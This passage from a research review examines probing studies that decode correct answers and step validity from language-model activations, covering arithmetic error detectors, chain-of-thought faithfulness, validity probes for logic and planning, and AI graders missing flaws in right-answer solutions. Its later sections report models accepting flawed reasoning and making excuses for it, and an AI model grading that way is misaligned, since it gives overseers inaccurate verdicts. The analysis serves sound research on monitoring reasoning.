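The two probes together make an error detector, which predicts a mistake when their digits differ, for example when one decodes a 7 as the digit about to appear and the other decodes a 6 as the true digit. Sun and colleagues built three such detectors, from pairs of circular, logistic and neural-network probes. For a fourth, they trained two circular probes jointly to predict errors from the difference between their angles. The fifth was a single neural network trained on the labels "right" and "wrong" instead of digits. Most of the five detectors exceeded 90% accuracy in the late layers, and some approached 95%.

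Comparing decoded digits clearly finds errors, but this doesn't mean that the single network compares digits, or that Gemma does. Suppose the model's wrong digits were always one too high. A probe could then find the true digit from an activation that contained only the digit about to appear and a signal that this sum is likely to go wrong. It could subtract 1 whenever that signal was present, even if the model never represented the true digit. The true digit might also be the model's second most likely next token, since the model determines its output in the late layers.

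To test whether a detector compares the written digit with the true one, researchers could change the part of the activation that encodes the true digit and leave the written digit unchanged. If the detector compares the two, its prediction should change. Sun and colleagues report no such intervention, so their results show only that the information is present in the activations.

Accuracy on a balanced dataset is also a poor measure of how useful the detector would be in practice. Among 100,000 ordinary additions, the model would get about 1,040 wrong. A detector that is right on 95% of the wrong sums and 95% of the correct ones would catch 988 of the mistakes but raise 4,948 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

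### From sums to word problems

Sun and colleagues then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They used only the problems that need just addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had the model write each step as an equation. At the equals sign, the best probes predicted the written digit with about 92% accuracy and the true digit with 80% to 90%. Error detectors trained only on isolated sums reached about 85% accuracy on these word problems, almost as high as detectors trained on the word problems. This is good evidence that the probes use something general about addition, not just the format of the prompt.

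The researchers took one equation from each solution, either the first wrong one or, if none was wrong, the first equation. The correct examples therefore always come from the start of a solution, while the wrong ones may come later. This limits what else the experiment can show, because a detector trained on these examples could partly rely on position. A detector trained on isolated sums could not have learned to do this.

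The selection also ties each step's label to the rest of the solution, because every correct equation comes from a solution with no arithmetic mistakes. No equation follows an earlier arithmetic mistake, so the data never include a case like "38 − 6 = 32", where the subtraction is right but 38 is wrong. An isolated sum has only one step, so its result is also the final answer. The study therefore separates the number written from the number that is right, but it can't separate a valid step from a right answer.

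When the model could word its steps freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72% on a balanced set. The best probe for the digit the model was about to write still reached 87%, but the best probe for the true digit reached only 69%, so the right number is evidently harder to recover in ordinary text.

Sun and colleagues also used a detector to choose steps for the model to redo. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. When told that a step looked suspicious, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. A probe can find information about the right digit that seems to help the model little on a second attempt. The experiment doesn't test whether the model uses what the probes read, because the intervention changes the text and not the activations.

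### When intermediate values appear

Sun and colleagues read the activations at one point in each step. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tracked values through the whole problem and chain of thought. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Examples in the prompt showed the models how to answer by copying the equations, working out B = 5, substituting it and giving A = 6. They trained a separate linear probe for every variable, token position and layer.

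Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe predicted B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. During the chain, accuracy for both rose to almost 100%, passing 90% only in the equation that states the value, a few tokens before the number itself. Nine models showed the same pattern. The models apparently did not solve the problem in advance and then write out a justification.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about simple sums in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, an earlier version of the study. The probe for B was 99.7% accurate before the chain began, and the researchers concluded that the model had already solved "2 + 3". They also found that the model worked out a variable the problem didn't need, with 99.1% accuracy, but that figure is 43.7% in the published version.

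Memorisation by the probes probably explains most of the change. The numbers and results are all single digits, so there are only 55 possible additions and 55 possible subtractions. With 10,000 training problems, each of these appears about 90 times for every such equation in a problem. A probe can learn that "2" and "3" with a plus sign go with "5", even if the model has stored only the question. The published version rules this out by keeping every expression in the test set out of the training set. Probes can still succeed under this rule, since accuracy during the chain remains close to 100%. This kind of memorisation is much less of a concern for Sun and colleagues, whose probes were trained on 560 of about 320,000 possible sums.

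Patching gives more direct evidence. In the published version, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems and copied the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, from one run into the other. They kept the rest of the chain fixed and checked whether the next number changed to match the other problem. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the chain could change the number after "B =", but patching the same equation in the original question had almost no effect. The final answer also depended mostly on the recent part of the chain. In several other models, the question had a weak effect on B.

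In the earlier version, the researchers tested conflicting information by replacing the activations at the end of "B = 2 + 4" in the question with those for "B = 2 + 3". The model's answer changed to match the new equation in all 2,000 cases when it wrote its own chain, but never when they forced it to keep the original chain. The second result shows that the answer follows the written chain. The first does not show that the model had calculated B early, because the patched activations probably also contained the new digit, which the model could copy into its chain.

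If this holds for mistakes, a model that has written "3 × 12 = 38" will continue with "38 − 6 = 32", which is valid given the written 38 but not gold-state valid, since 3 × 12 is 36. The experiments don't test this directly, because the models almost never made mistakes and the problems contained none.

### Why models that can add fail to check a sum

A model that can calculate the right number could check a step by comparing that number with the one written. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that small models mostly don't do this. Each prompt contains a word problem and a short solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. So, Jane has 13 apples", and the model has to say whether the reasoning is valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, the final answer, or both. When both were wrong, they contained the same number.

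The table shows how often the models judged both a faulty solution and its correct twin properly.

| Model | Wrong equation only | Wrong answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models computed every sum correctly when prompted for the result, and failed only to detect the error in "5 + 8 = 16. So, Jane has 16 apples".

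To find out why, the researchers looked for the *circuit* behind the verdict, meaning the small set of connections between model components that produces it. They compared each faulty solution with its correct twin and estimated how much each connection contributed to the verdict:

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{faulty}} - z_{\text{correct}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}$$

Here *z* is the activation that passes along the connection, and *P* measures how strongly the model prefers one verdict to the other. The formula approximates the result of patching without a separate run for every connection. The researchers then added connections in order of estimated effect until the circuit reproduced 99% to 101% of the model's preference. They repeated this for eight wordings of the problem and kept the connections that recurred. Fewer than 0.1% of all connections were enough. Many of the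 important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

Some attention heads there, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call *consistency heads*, respond to whether two numbers match. They attend strongly from the answer's digits to the corresponding digits in the equation if the numbers agree, and less if they differ. They can detect that "5 + 8 = 16" and "13 apples" disagree, but they can't distinguish a solution that gives 16 both times from a correct one.

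In the first causal test, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads with those from a solution in which only the equation was wrong. They multiplied the substituted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, although a head's attention weights normally add up to 1. They also patched random heads as a control. With the consistency heads patched, all four models became much better at rejecting solutions with the same mistake in both places. The test shows that these heads can control the verdict, but it exaggerates how strongly they do so in normal use.

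The models seem to compute the correct sum too late for the consistency heads to use it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28, while a linear probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. An attention head can use only what earlier layers have produced, so it can't compare the written number with a sum computed in later ones.

To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activation at the first digit of the sum in layer 22 and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. All the sums lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1, and the activation there can contain a prediction of the second. Adding it puts the correct digit next to the written one early enough for the model to compare them. The share of pairs that Qwen2.5-1.5B judged correctly rose by about 81 percentage points for mistakes repeated in both places, with little loss on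 mistakes in the equation alone. The other Qwen model and Phi-3 Mini also improved greatly, but Llama 3.2 3B improved only modestly.

Timing doesn't explain every difference between the models. In Phi-3 Mini, a probe could read the correct sum fairly well in the middle layers, which fits the model's better score of 41%. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also had moderate probe accuracy there and was the worst of the four at finding repeated mistakes, so a model may represent the correct sum early enough and still not use it.

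The verdict depends largely on content, specifically on whether two numbers in the text match, which is the most important result for the question of separate encoding. A validity probe trained on solutions with one wrong number could succeed by detecting the mismatch, then fail when the mistake is repeated. The circuit works across eight wordings, and the circuits for the two positions of the mistake overlap heavily, but this shows only narrow transfer because every problem is a sum of two single-digit numbers. The models are also small and had to answer without writing out a check. Recalculating the sum in words would put the right number into the text, where even the first layers could use it.

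### Classifying steps by how the model computed them

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of error in how a model produces a step. Their method, CRV, first replaces the part of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that transforms each token's vector separately. The replacement, a *transcoder*, imitates that part using features that are mostly inactive, like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each reasoning step, CRV then builds an *attribution graph*, which traces how the input tokens and active features influence the model's next-token scores.

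They cut the graph down to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence and summarise it in a list of numbers, including the model's confidence, the strength of the active features and the density of the connections. A classifier based on decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct. The training data came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. A program checked the steps in the two artificial tasks. A larger language model labelled the GSM8K steps, and people reviewed a substantial part of its labels.

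When CRV was tested on steps from the task it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.925 for arithmetic, 0.759 for Boolean expressions and 0.702 for GSM8K. The best competing methods, which used only the model's scores for the next token, reached 0.765, 0.588 and 0.626. But to catch 95% of the errors, CRV would also flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps.

Linear probes on ordinary activations scored only 0.53 to 0.56. These scores don't necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues' results, because correctness was harder to detect in this setup. Sun and colleagues read the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the digit, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged them over all the tokens of a step, which could easily dilute a signal that is strong at one token. Errors in their data were also rare, at 0.2% of the Boolean steps, and included mistakes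 other than wrong sums. The activations may therefore contain information about correctness that these probes did not extract.

The graph's structure also contributes less than the method's name suggests. On arithmetic, removing the measures of the graph's shape lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the statistics on individual features instead lowered it to 0.883, and removing the overall statistics, which include confidence, lowered it to 0.896. Much of the signal seems to come from which features are active and how strongly, though the three groups overlap enough that each can partly replace the others.

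If an invalid step had the same signature whatever it was about, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. These are the AUROCs when the training and test tasks differ:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

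Classifiers trained on one artificial task transferred modestly to the other, but transfer to or from GSM8K was close to chance or slightly below it. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, but it could have learned a different rule for each. These results count against a general signature of invalidity in these graphs. They don't rule one out elsewhere in the activations, since the summaries discard most of what the graphs contain.

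Zhao and colleagues tested causation on individual mistakes. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote "7 × 14 = 98" when it should have added 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected a mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

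The equation "7 × 14 = 98" is true, so a detector that only compared the written number with the right product would accept it. The mistake is multiplying when addition was needed, and the choice of operation is part of the step's content. Suppressing multiplication fixed this step, but it could cause errors where multiplication is right. The intervention shows that researchers can correct a step by changing its content, but leaves open whether the model represents the step's validity in a way they could change instead.

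## The same step made valid or invalid by changing the problem

The validity of a step depends on the problem as well as on the step's own text. For example, the equation "7 × 14 = 98" is true, but it was the wrong step for the expression that Llama 3.1 8B was evaluating. Researchers can therefore keep a step's text fixed and change the problem so that the step becomes valid or invalid. If a probe reliably scores the valid copy higher, the step's wording and numbers can't explain the difference.

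*Outcome Is Not Verification* applies this idea to arithmetic and logic, and examines whether a probe trained to predict right answers also detects invalid steps. The manuscript is formatted as an anonymous submission to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Uyar (2026) lists it on a personal research page as sole author and names no journal or conference, so it is best treated as unreviewed.

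The logic results are good evidence that activations contain information about a step beyond whether the answer is right. The arithmetic results are much weaker evidence. In both datasets, most steps labelled invalid probably follow correctly from an earlier mistake, which limits what the experiment can show about validity in the ordinary sense.

### One pair worked through

Each arithmetic problem lists starting numbers and takes seven lines to solve. Three lines form a main branch that leads to the answer, three form a side branch that the answer doesn't use, and one line states the answer. Each problem has a twin, made by changing a starting number in one branch.

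For each pair, the dataset stores a correct solution to the original problem, a correct solution to the changed problem, and a *spliced trace*. The spliced trace is in effect the original solution copied under the changed problem, because it keeps the original lines for the branch that changed and the other branch is the same in both problems.

In the example below, only the line "u₂ = u₁ + x₂ = 10" comes from the manuscript, and the rest is an illustration. The main branch starts with x₀ = 3, x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 2, and the changed problem has x₁ = 6.

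| Line | Original solution | Correct solution to changed problem | Spliced trace | Label in the spliced trace | Does the spliced line follow from the problem and earlier lines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ = x₀ + x₁ | 7 | 9 | 7 | invalid | no |
| u₂ = u₁ + x₂ | 10 | 12 | 10 | invalid | yes |
| u₃ = u₂ − x₃ | 8 | 10 | 8 | invalid | yes |
| Three side-branch lines | 6, 8, 4 | 6, 8, 4 | 6, 8, 4 | valid | yes |
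| Answer = u₃ | 8 | 10 | 8 | invalid | yes |

The line "u₂ = u₁ + x₂ = 10" is right in the original problem and wrong in the changed one, although its text is the same in both. The manuscript calls such a pair of lines a *strict same-step flip*. This spliced trace ends in a wrong answer because the change was in the main branch. If the change is in the side branch instead, the three side-branch lines become wrong but the answer stays right.

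The manuscript calls traces with side-branch errors "recoverable" and those with main-branch errors "doomed". These names describe only the stored answer, not recoverability as defined earlier. Subhnil and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of invalid steps might not find the step at which the model's own continuations stop succeeding.

The logic problems replace numbers with facts and rules. A typical line is "R2: P02 & P10 → P03", which applies a rule to two facts and derives a third. The line is right only if both facts hold in the problem. Each solution has three main-branch lines, two side-branch lines and an answer.

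The design produces many steps whose validity and answer correctness disagree. The published totals imply that the large arithmetic training set has 14,400 invalid steps in right-answer traces and 14,400 valid steps in wrong-answer traces. The earlier 1,000-step example had only 100 steps of these two kinds.

### Two ways to score a probe

*Flip accuracy* is the share of flips in which the probe gives the valid copy a higher score than the invalid copy:

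$$\text{FlipAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,s(h_i^{\text{valid}}) > s(h_i^{\text{invalid}})\,\big]$$

*N* is the number of flips, *h* is the activation for a copy of the line, and *s* is the probe's score. Suppose the probe scores "u₂ = u₁ + x₂ = 10" at 0.58 in the original problem and 0.55 in the changed one. That counts as a success, although a monitor with a cutoff of 0.5 would accept both copies. Any general bias toward certain wordings or positions affects both copies equally, so it doesn't change flip accuracy.

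The *process-verification score* (PVS) compares different steps with one another, but only among traces with the same answer correctness:

$$\text{PVS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{AUROC}(s_t, y_t \mid o = 1) + \text{AUROC}(s_t, y_t \mid o = 0)\big]$$

The label *y*ₜ is the gold-state validity of a step, and *o* is 1 if the trace's answer is right and 0 otherwise. A probe that detects only answer correctness therefore has a PVS of 0.5.

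The model is Qwen3-4B, which reads the prepared traces without writing any of them. An *outcome probe* and a *validity probe* use the same activations, the same steps and the same linear form. The outcome probe learns to predict from every step whether the trace's answer is right, and the validity probe learns the gold-state labels. Training uses two wordings of the steps, and the test set adds a third. These are the results of the large runs, which have 480 test pairs in each subject:

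| Measure | Arithmetic, outcome probe | Arithmetic, validity probe | Logic, outcome probe | Logic, validity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip accuracy, all wordings | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Flip accuracy, unseen wording | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| PVS, all wordings | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.975 |
| PVS, unseen wording | 0.655 | 0.691 | 0.650 | 0.969 |
| First invalid step located, all wordings | 0.669 | 0.626 | 0.831 | 0.961 |
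| First invalid step located, unseen wording | 0.671 | 0.438 | 0.753 | 0.883 |

The validity probe wins on flip accuracy and PVS in every comparison, but the only large difference is in the PVS for logic.

### The outcome probe detects more than outcomes

A probe that detected answer correctness perfectly and nothing else would score about 0.786 on the arithmetic flips. Of every seven arithmetic flips, four are in the main branch or the answer line, so the valid copy comes from a right-answer trace and the invalid copy from a wrong-answer trace. The other three are in the side branch, and both copies come from right-answer traces. The probe would get the first four right and guess on the other three, for a flip accuracy of 5.5/7. The corresponding limit in logic is 5/6, or 0.833.

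The outcome probe exceeds both limits. Even if it got every main-branch flip right, it would have to get about 64% of the side-branch flips right to reach its arithmetic score of 0.845, and more than 98% to reach its logic score of 0.995. Answer correctness can't help with the side-branch flips because it is the same for both copies.

This may happen because every wrong answer in the training data comes with main-branch lines that disagree with the problem, so a probe can predict wrong answers by detecting such disagreement. The same signal then works in the side branch, although errors there don't affect the answer. The outcome probe therefore seems to have partly learned to detect errors, which makes the two probes less distinct than their names suggest. A single direction can also carry information about both properties.

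The PVS in logic still shows a clear difference, because the outcome probe's training labels penalise it there. Every step in a wrong-answer trace has the label "wrong", including valid side-branch steps, while invalid side-branch steps in a right-answer trace have the label "right". These labels can push the scores of different steps in the wrong direction without changing which copy of the same step scores higher.

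Flip accuracy and PVS can move in opposite directions. A third probe, trained on validity labels with an extra reward for ranking flips correctly, had the highest flip accuracy in arithmetic, 0.907, but its PVS was 0.703, below the ordinary validity probe's 0.730. In logic, its PVS fell to 0.796.

### A shortcut through the branches

The wrong-answer traces used for the process-verification score all have a faulty main branch and a correct side branch, so a step in them is valid exactly when it is in the side branch. A probe that recognised the branch, perhaps from its variable names, could, without any information about validity, get an AUROC of 1 on the half of the score that uses these traces.

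Right-answer traces are more informative, since their side-branch lines are sometimes valid and sometimes not. The manuscript gives only the average AUROC of the two halves, but in logic the validity probe's average of 0.975 means that it scores at least 0.95 among right-answer traces. A probe that only recognised the branch would score at most 0.857 there, because it couldn't separate valid side-branch lines from invalid ones. The validity probe must therefore detect something besides the branch, and its perfect flip accuracy supports this.

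We can't draw that conclusion from the arithmetic score of 0.730, because the lower limit among right-answer traces is only 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A probe that combined the branch with answer correctness could score 0.906 overall without detecting the validity of any line. The flips are better evidence here, because the validity probe can only reach 0.864 by classifying at least 68% of the side-branch flips correctly.

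The manuscript also measures whether a probe's scores for invalid steps still depend on whether the answer is right, by subtracting their average in wrong-answer traces from their average in right-answer traces. For the validity probe, the difference is 0.024 in arithmetic and −0.323 in logic. The logic difference is large but has no clear interpretation, because the invalid steps are all in the side branch when the answer is right and in the main branch or the answer line when it is wrong.

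In the flips, the valid copy of a line always appears under the original problem and the invalid copy under the changed one. If the changes left a recognisable mark, for example by usually making a number larger, a probe could also use that mark to rank the copies correctly without comparing the line with the problem. Adding the reverse splice, which places lines from the changed problem's solution under the original problem, would remove this cue.

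### Carried errors count as invalid

A more basic problem is that the labels don't separate new mistakes from carried errors like the one in the egg problem. In the worked example, the spliced trace has four lines labelled invalid, but only "u₁ = x₀ + x₁ = 7" is a new mistake. The next line correctly concludes that u₂ = 10, given u₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3.

The published counts show that every line in the changed branch becomes invalid. If each line builds on the one before, as in the example, then five of every seven arithmetic lines counted as invalid, and five of every seven flips, are still valid in the ordinary sense. The line "u₂ = u₁ + x₂ = 10" follows from the earlier lines in both traces, but its number agrees with the problem in only one of them.

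A probe could therefore score well by detecting that a branch has departed from the problem, without checking whether each line follows from the last. Separating the two standards would require a different continuation. After "u₁ = 7" in the changed problem, the next line could be "u₂ = 10", which follows but is false, or "u₂ = 12", which is true but doesn't follow. A probe for gold-state validity should score 12 higher, while a probe for ordinary validity should score 10 higher.

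Researchers disagree about how to label steps that depend on an earlier error. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, insert an error into a correct chain and recompute all the later steps to agree with it. They label only the inserted step as the first error, and check that it does not follow from the steps before it. *PRISM* (2026) uses a language model to judge solutions and instructs it to give −1 to a wrong step and to any later step that depends on it. The spliced traces resemble Chi and Wang's data, but their labels are closer to those in *PRISM*.

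Some evidence suggests that activations differ between new errors and errors carried over from earlier steps. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) projected activations onto a few directions chosen to separate first errors from correct steps. They found that 83.9% of first errors were more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later steps. In a normal distribution, about 32% of values are that far from the mean, so many steps after an error look much like correct ones. But Alvarez and Baheri chose the directions mainly to make first errors stand out and gave later steps only a quarter of the weight, which favours this result.

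We would expect this pattern if the model calculates each number from the lines it has just read. In the patching experiments on chains of thought, the next number depended mostly on the recent part of the chain and hardly at all on the original question. After reading "u₁ = 7", the model may well predict 10 rather than 12, in which case it would not detect an error in "u₂ = 10". This could explain the weak arithmetic results. If it does, flip accuracy should be higher on the first line of a branch than on later lines, but the published figures combine all the lines, so we can't use them to check this.

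Schouten and colleagues describe a similar choice for statements. A model could treat any premise the text asserts as true, or it could use its own estimate of whether the premise is true. They define an error score for each possibility, and a probe can't score zero on both if the premise affects its output at all. An experiment on spliced traces could use the same idea to test whether a probe treats "u₁ = 7" as true when it scores the next line.

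### Locating the first invalid step

To be useful as a monitor, a probe has to find where a solution first goes wrong. *Outcome Is Not Verification* tests this by flagging the first line whose probe score falls below a cutoff chosen on separate validation problems. The probe is correct if it flags the first invalid line, or if it flags nothing in a solution without errors.

With the unseen wording, the outcome probe scores 0.671 in arithmetic and the validity probe scores 0.438. Two of every three stored traces contain no errors, so a probe that never flags anything would score 0.667. The outcome probe scores barely higher than that, so its lead over the validity probe doesn't show any ability to locate errors, although the manuscript treats the result as a sign that locating errors is a harder test of transfer. The third probe, with the extra reward for flips, scores exactly 0.667 in logic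 on both test sets.

The validity probe's 0.438 is a real failure. Even if it got every spliced trace wrong, it must also have raised a false alarm in about a third of the error-free traces. Its flip accuracy fell only from 0.864 to 0.817 with the new wording. The main problem is therefore probably that the new wording shifts all the scores, which flip accuracy can't detect, so a cutoff chosen for other wordings no longer fits.

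In logic, the validity probe locates errors well. Its score of 0.961 means it found the right line in at least 88% of the spliced traces, and its score of 0.883 with the unseen wording means it did so in at least 65%. But this task is easier than locating errors in ordinary reasoning, because the errors always begin at the first line of a branch.

### How far the result reaches

A probe on the last line of each trace predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.972 in logic but only 0.625 in arithmetic. The manuscript's general claim is that strong information about outcomes does not guarantee good detection of invalid steps. In arithmetic, this information is weak, though averaging the activations over a whole line may hide part of it, as it may have done for the linear probes in Zhao and colleagues' study.

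The large runs use one model and one random seed. The 5,040 arithmetic flips in the test set are far from independent because they come from only 480 pairs of problems, each repeated in three wordings, so a gap of 0.019 between the probes may not be meaningful. In smaller runs with three seeds, the validity probe had the higher PVS every time. It also had the higher flip accuracy in all three arithmetic runs, but in only two of the three logic runs.

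The experiments also don't compare the directions of the two probes, or test causally whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. For logic problems, they support the weakest of the three claims about separate encoding, that gold-state validity and answer correctness can be decoded separately. The errors are artificial, unlike those in flawed solutions that people have checked by hand.

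Uyar's *Binary Context Sufficiency in Hidden States* used a related design for questions that require several facts. The question stayed the same while the supporting text varied between sufficient, sufficient but mixed with irrelevant material, incomplete and misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe separated sufficient from insufficient text with an AUROC of 0.952. The evidence for a finer three-way distinction was weaker. The study extends the idea beyond artificial arithmetic and logic, but it tests whether a text contains enough evidence rather than whether a step follows from it.

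### Valid actions in a plan

The paired problems keep the step fixed and vary the problem. An experiment can also keep the problem and the earlier steps fixed and compare many possible next steps. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) did this for planning, where exact rules determine whether an action is valid.

Emami and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on example plans for two tasks. In Blocksworld, a robot arm has to build a given stack of blocks, and it can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, airplanes deliver packages. After training, they let the model solve 166 new problems in each task. They stopped each plan at a random point, appended every possible next action in turn, and recorded the activations for that action.

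Linear probes then predicted whether the action was valid. More than 90% of the actions were often invalid, so a probe could get high accuracy by rejecting everything. Emami and colleagues therefore used the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is the share of the probe's "valid" labels that are correct, and *R* is the share of valid actions that the probe labels valid. A probe that labels every action invalid scores 0. The validity probes scored about 1.0 in the middle and upper layers, whichever kind of plan the model was trained on.

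Separate probes for facts about the state after the action had uneven results. In Blocksworld, the probe for whether the arm is empty was nearly perfect, but probes for which block is on top of which did badly. The poor result is surprising because validity often depends on how the blocks are arranged. The activations might represent the arrangement in a way that linear probes can't read, or represent only whether the conditions for an action are met. Emami and colleagues suggest a less interesting explanation: the harder facts have very unequal numbers of true and false examples, which lowers the F1 score.

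The models' output probabilities often did not reflect the validity information that probes found in the activations. Models trained on random sequences of valid actions ranked every valid next action above every invalid one in about 80% of plans. Models trained on shortest or near-shortest plans did so in only 9% of Blocksworld plans and 4% of Logistics plans, although their validity probes were just as good. These models had learned to choose actions that lead to the goal, and gave almost no probability to valid but unhelpful actions.

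Validity could still be decoded on Blocksworld problems with 6 to 10 blocks, although the training problems had only 3 to 5. Models trained on ordinary random sequences did not reach the goal in any of these larger problems. In this setting, validity can therefore be decoded even when the model fails to reach the goal.

Probes may do better on planning and logic than on arithmetic because planning and logic mainly require checking whether facts hold, while arithmetic requires calculating a number. Training on the task may also have helped in planning. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the validity signal to choose its actions. They also analysed only plans whose steps were all valid, so no action built on an earlier mistake and the two standards of validity always gave the same result.

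## Flawed solutions with right answers

A grader who looks only at the answer would give full marks to the lucky trace in the egg example, so solutions of this kind can show whether a model judges the reasoning at all. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a thousand flawed solutions with right answers and had reasoning models (language models trained to write long chains of thought before answering) grade them. The models did much worse on these than on solutions whose reasoning and answer were both right or both wrong. The researchers attribute this to an *answer confirmation bias*, in which the right answer distorts the model's evaluation of the steps, in its activations as well as in its writing.

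The grading failures are well documented. The evidence for the claim about activations is much weaker, because the main probe may be detecting the model's verdict and the patching experiment introduces a new reason to reject the solution. Results in the study's appendix suggest that the activations contain more information about some flaws than the verdicts do.

### Four kinds of flaw

The flawed solutions come from sound ones in GSM8K, in MATH (a set of harder competition problems) and in *ProcessBench*. Each has one of four flaws:

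| Flaw | How it was made | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Remove a fact from the problem and keep the solution | The problem no longer gives the size of a class, but the solution starts from 24 students | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | A solution opens with "22+11=33" before it has derived 22 or 11 | 259 |
| Missing step | Delete an essential step | A solution goes from "40 miles left" to "25 miles between the stops" without subtracting 15 | 228 |
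| Circular reasoning | Have Gemini 3 Flash assert the answer in academic language | A solution declares that the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20" | 256 |

Models produce similar flaws on their own. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) classified cases in which a model reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. In some cases the reasoning left out evidence, and in others it assumed the answer.

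Two control sets contain 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong-answer solutions, so a grader might have recognised them by their style. Sun, Yeo and colleagues therefore generated 240 more in the style of the original solutions, and five models still caught 89% to almost 100% of them. The researchers report no such check for the circular solutions, whose inflated prose is very different from that of the sound ones, so the probes might be detecting style.

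### How models and people grade them

Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting a flaw. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself. Each gave a 3 to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and a lower grade to at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. But GPT-5 detected only 51.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%.

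On the same task, 195 American adults detected 74.5% of the flaws and solved 80.8% of the problems. They gave full marks to only 83.1% of the sound solutions, while the models accepted between 90.5% and 96.6%. Averaged over sound and flawed solutions, people's accuracy was 78.8%, and GPT-5's must lie between 71% and 74%. People therefore lead GPT-5 by 5 to 8 points on this measure, compared with 23 points on detecting flaws alone. They also worked only with problems derived from GSM8K, which are easier than the MATH problems in the models' test.

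Sun, Yeo and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the models' written evaluations to find out how they went wrong. Many evaluators first solved the problem themselves, found that the answer matched, and then missed the flaw or made excuses for it. The classification is rough. On 100 evaluations that people also labelled, Haiku agreed with them 73% of the time about whether the evaluator had solved the problem first or gone through the steps, compared with 62% for always choosing "went through the steps".

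An earlier paper, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), used a similar term for the way a model's own belief about the answer skews its reasoning. In the grading task, the answer instead comes from someone else's solution.

A simpler explanation, that models tend to accept whatever they are given, may account for some of the failures on missing premises, where the model should object to the problem itself. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT 5.2 accepted 36% of a set of artificial problems with contradictory conditions. But this tendency can't explain why models reject nearly all solutions with wrong answers.

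The nine models mostly caught the circular solutions, which have the surface structure of reasoning and little else. This suggests that style matters less than one might expect from *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which found that models used as judges favour text with that structure even if its logic is flawed. The nine models struggled with shuffled steps and did worst on missing ones.

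### Is a missing or shuffled step invalid?

The two flaws that models miss most often do not make a step logically invalid. In the table's example of a missing step, the full problem describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart. It omits "40 − 15 = 25", but the conclusion still follows from the 40 in the solution and the 15 in the problem.

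If a deleted line followed from the problem and the lines before it, then anything that followed with its help also follows without it. Deleting the line makes the solution harder to check, but every remaining line is as valid as before.

Shuffling the lines of a sound solution has the same limitation. Each line follows from the problem, directly or through other lines that do, so moving it doesn't change whether it follows. A reader who sees "22+11=33" first can't tell where the 22 came from, which is a good reason to mark the solution down. The shuffled solution justifies its steps poorly, but the steps are still valid.

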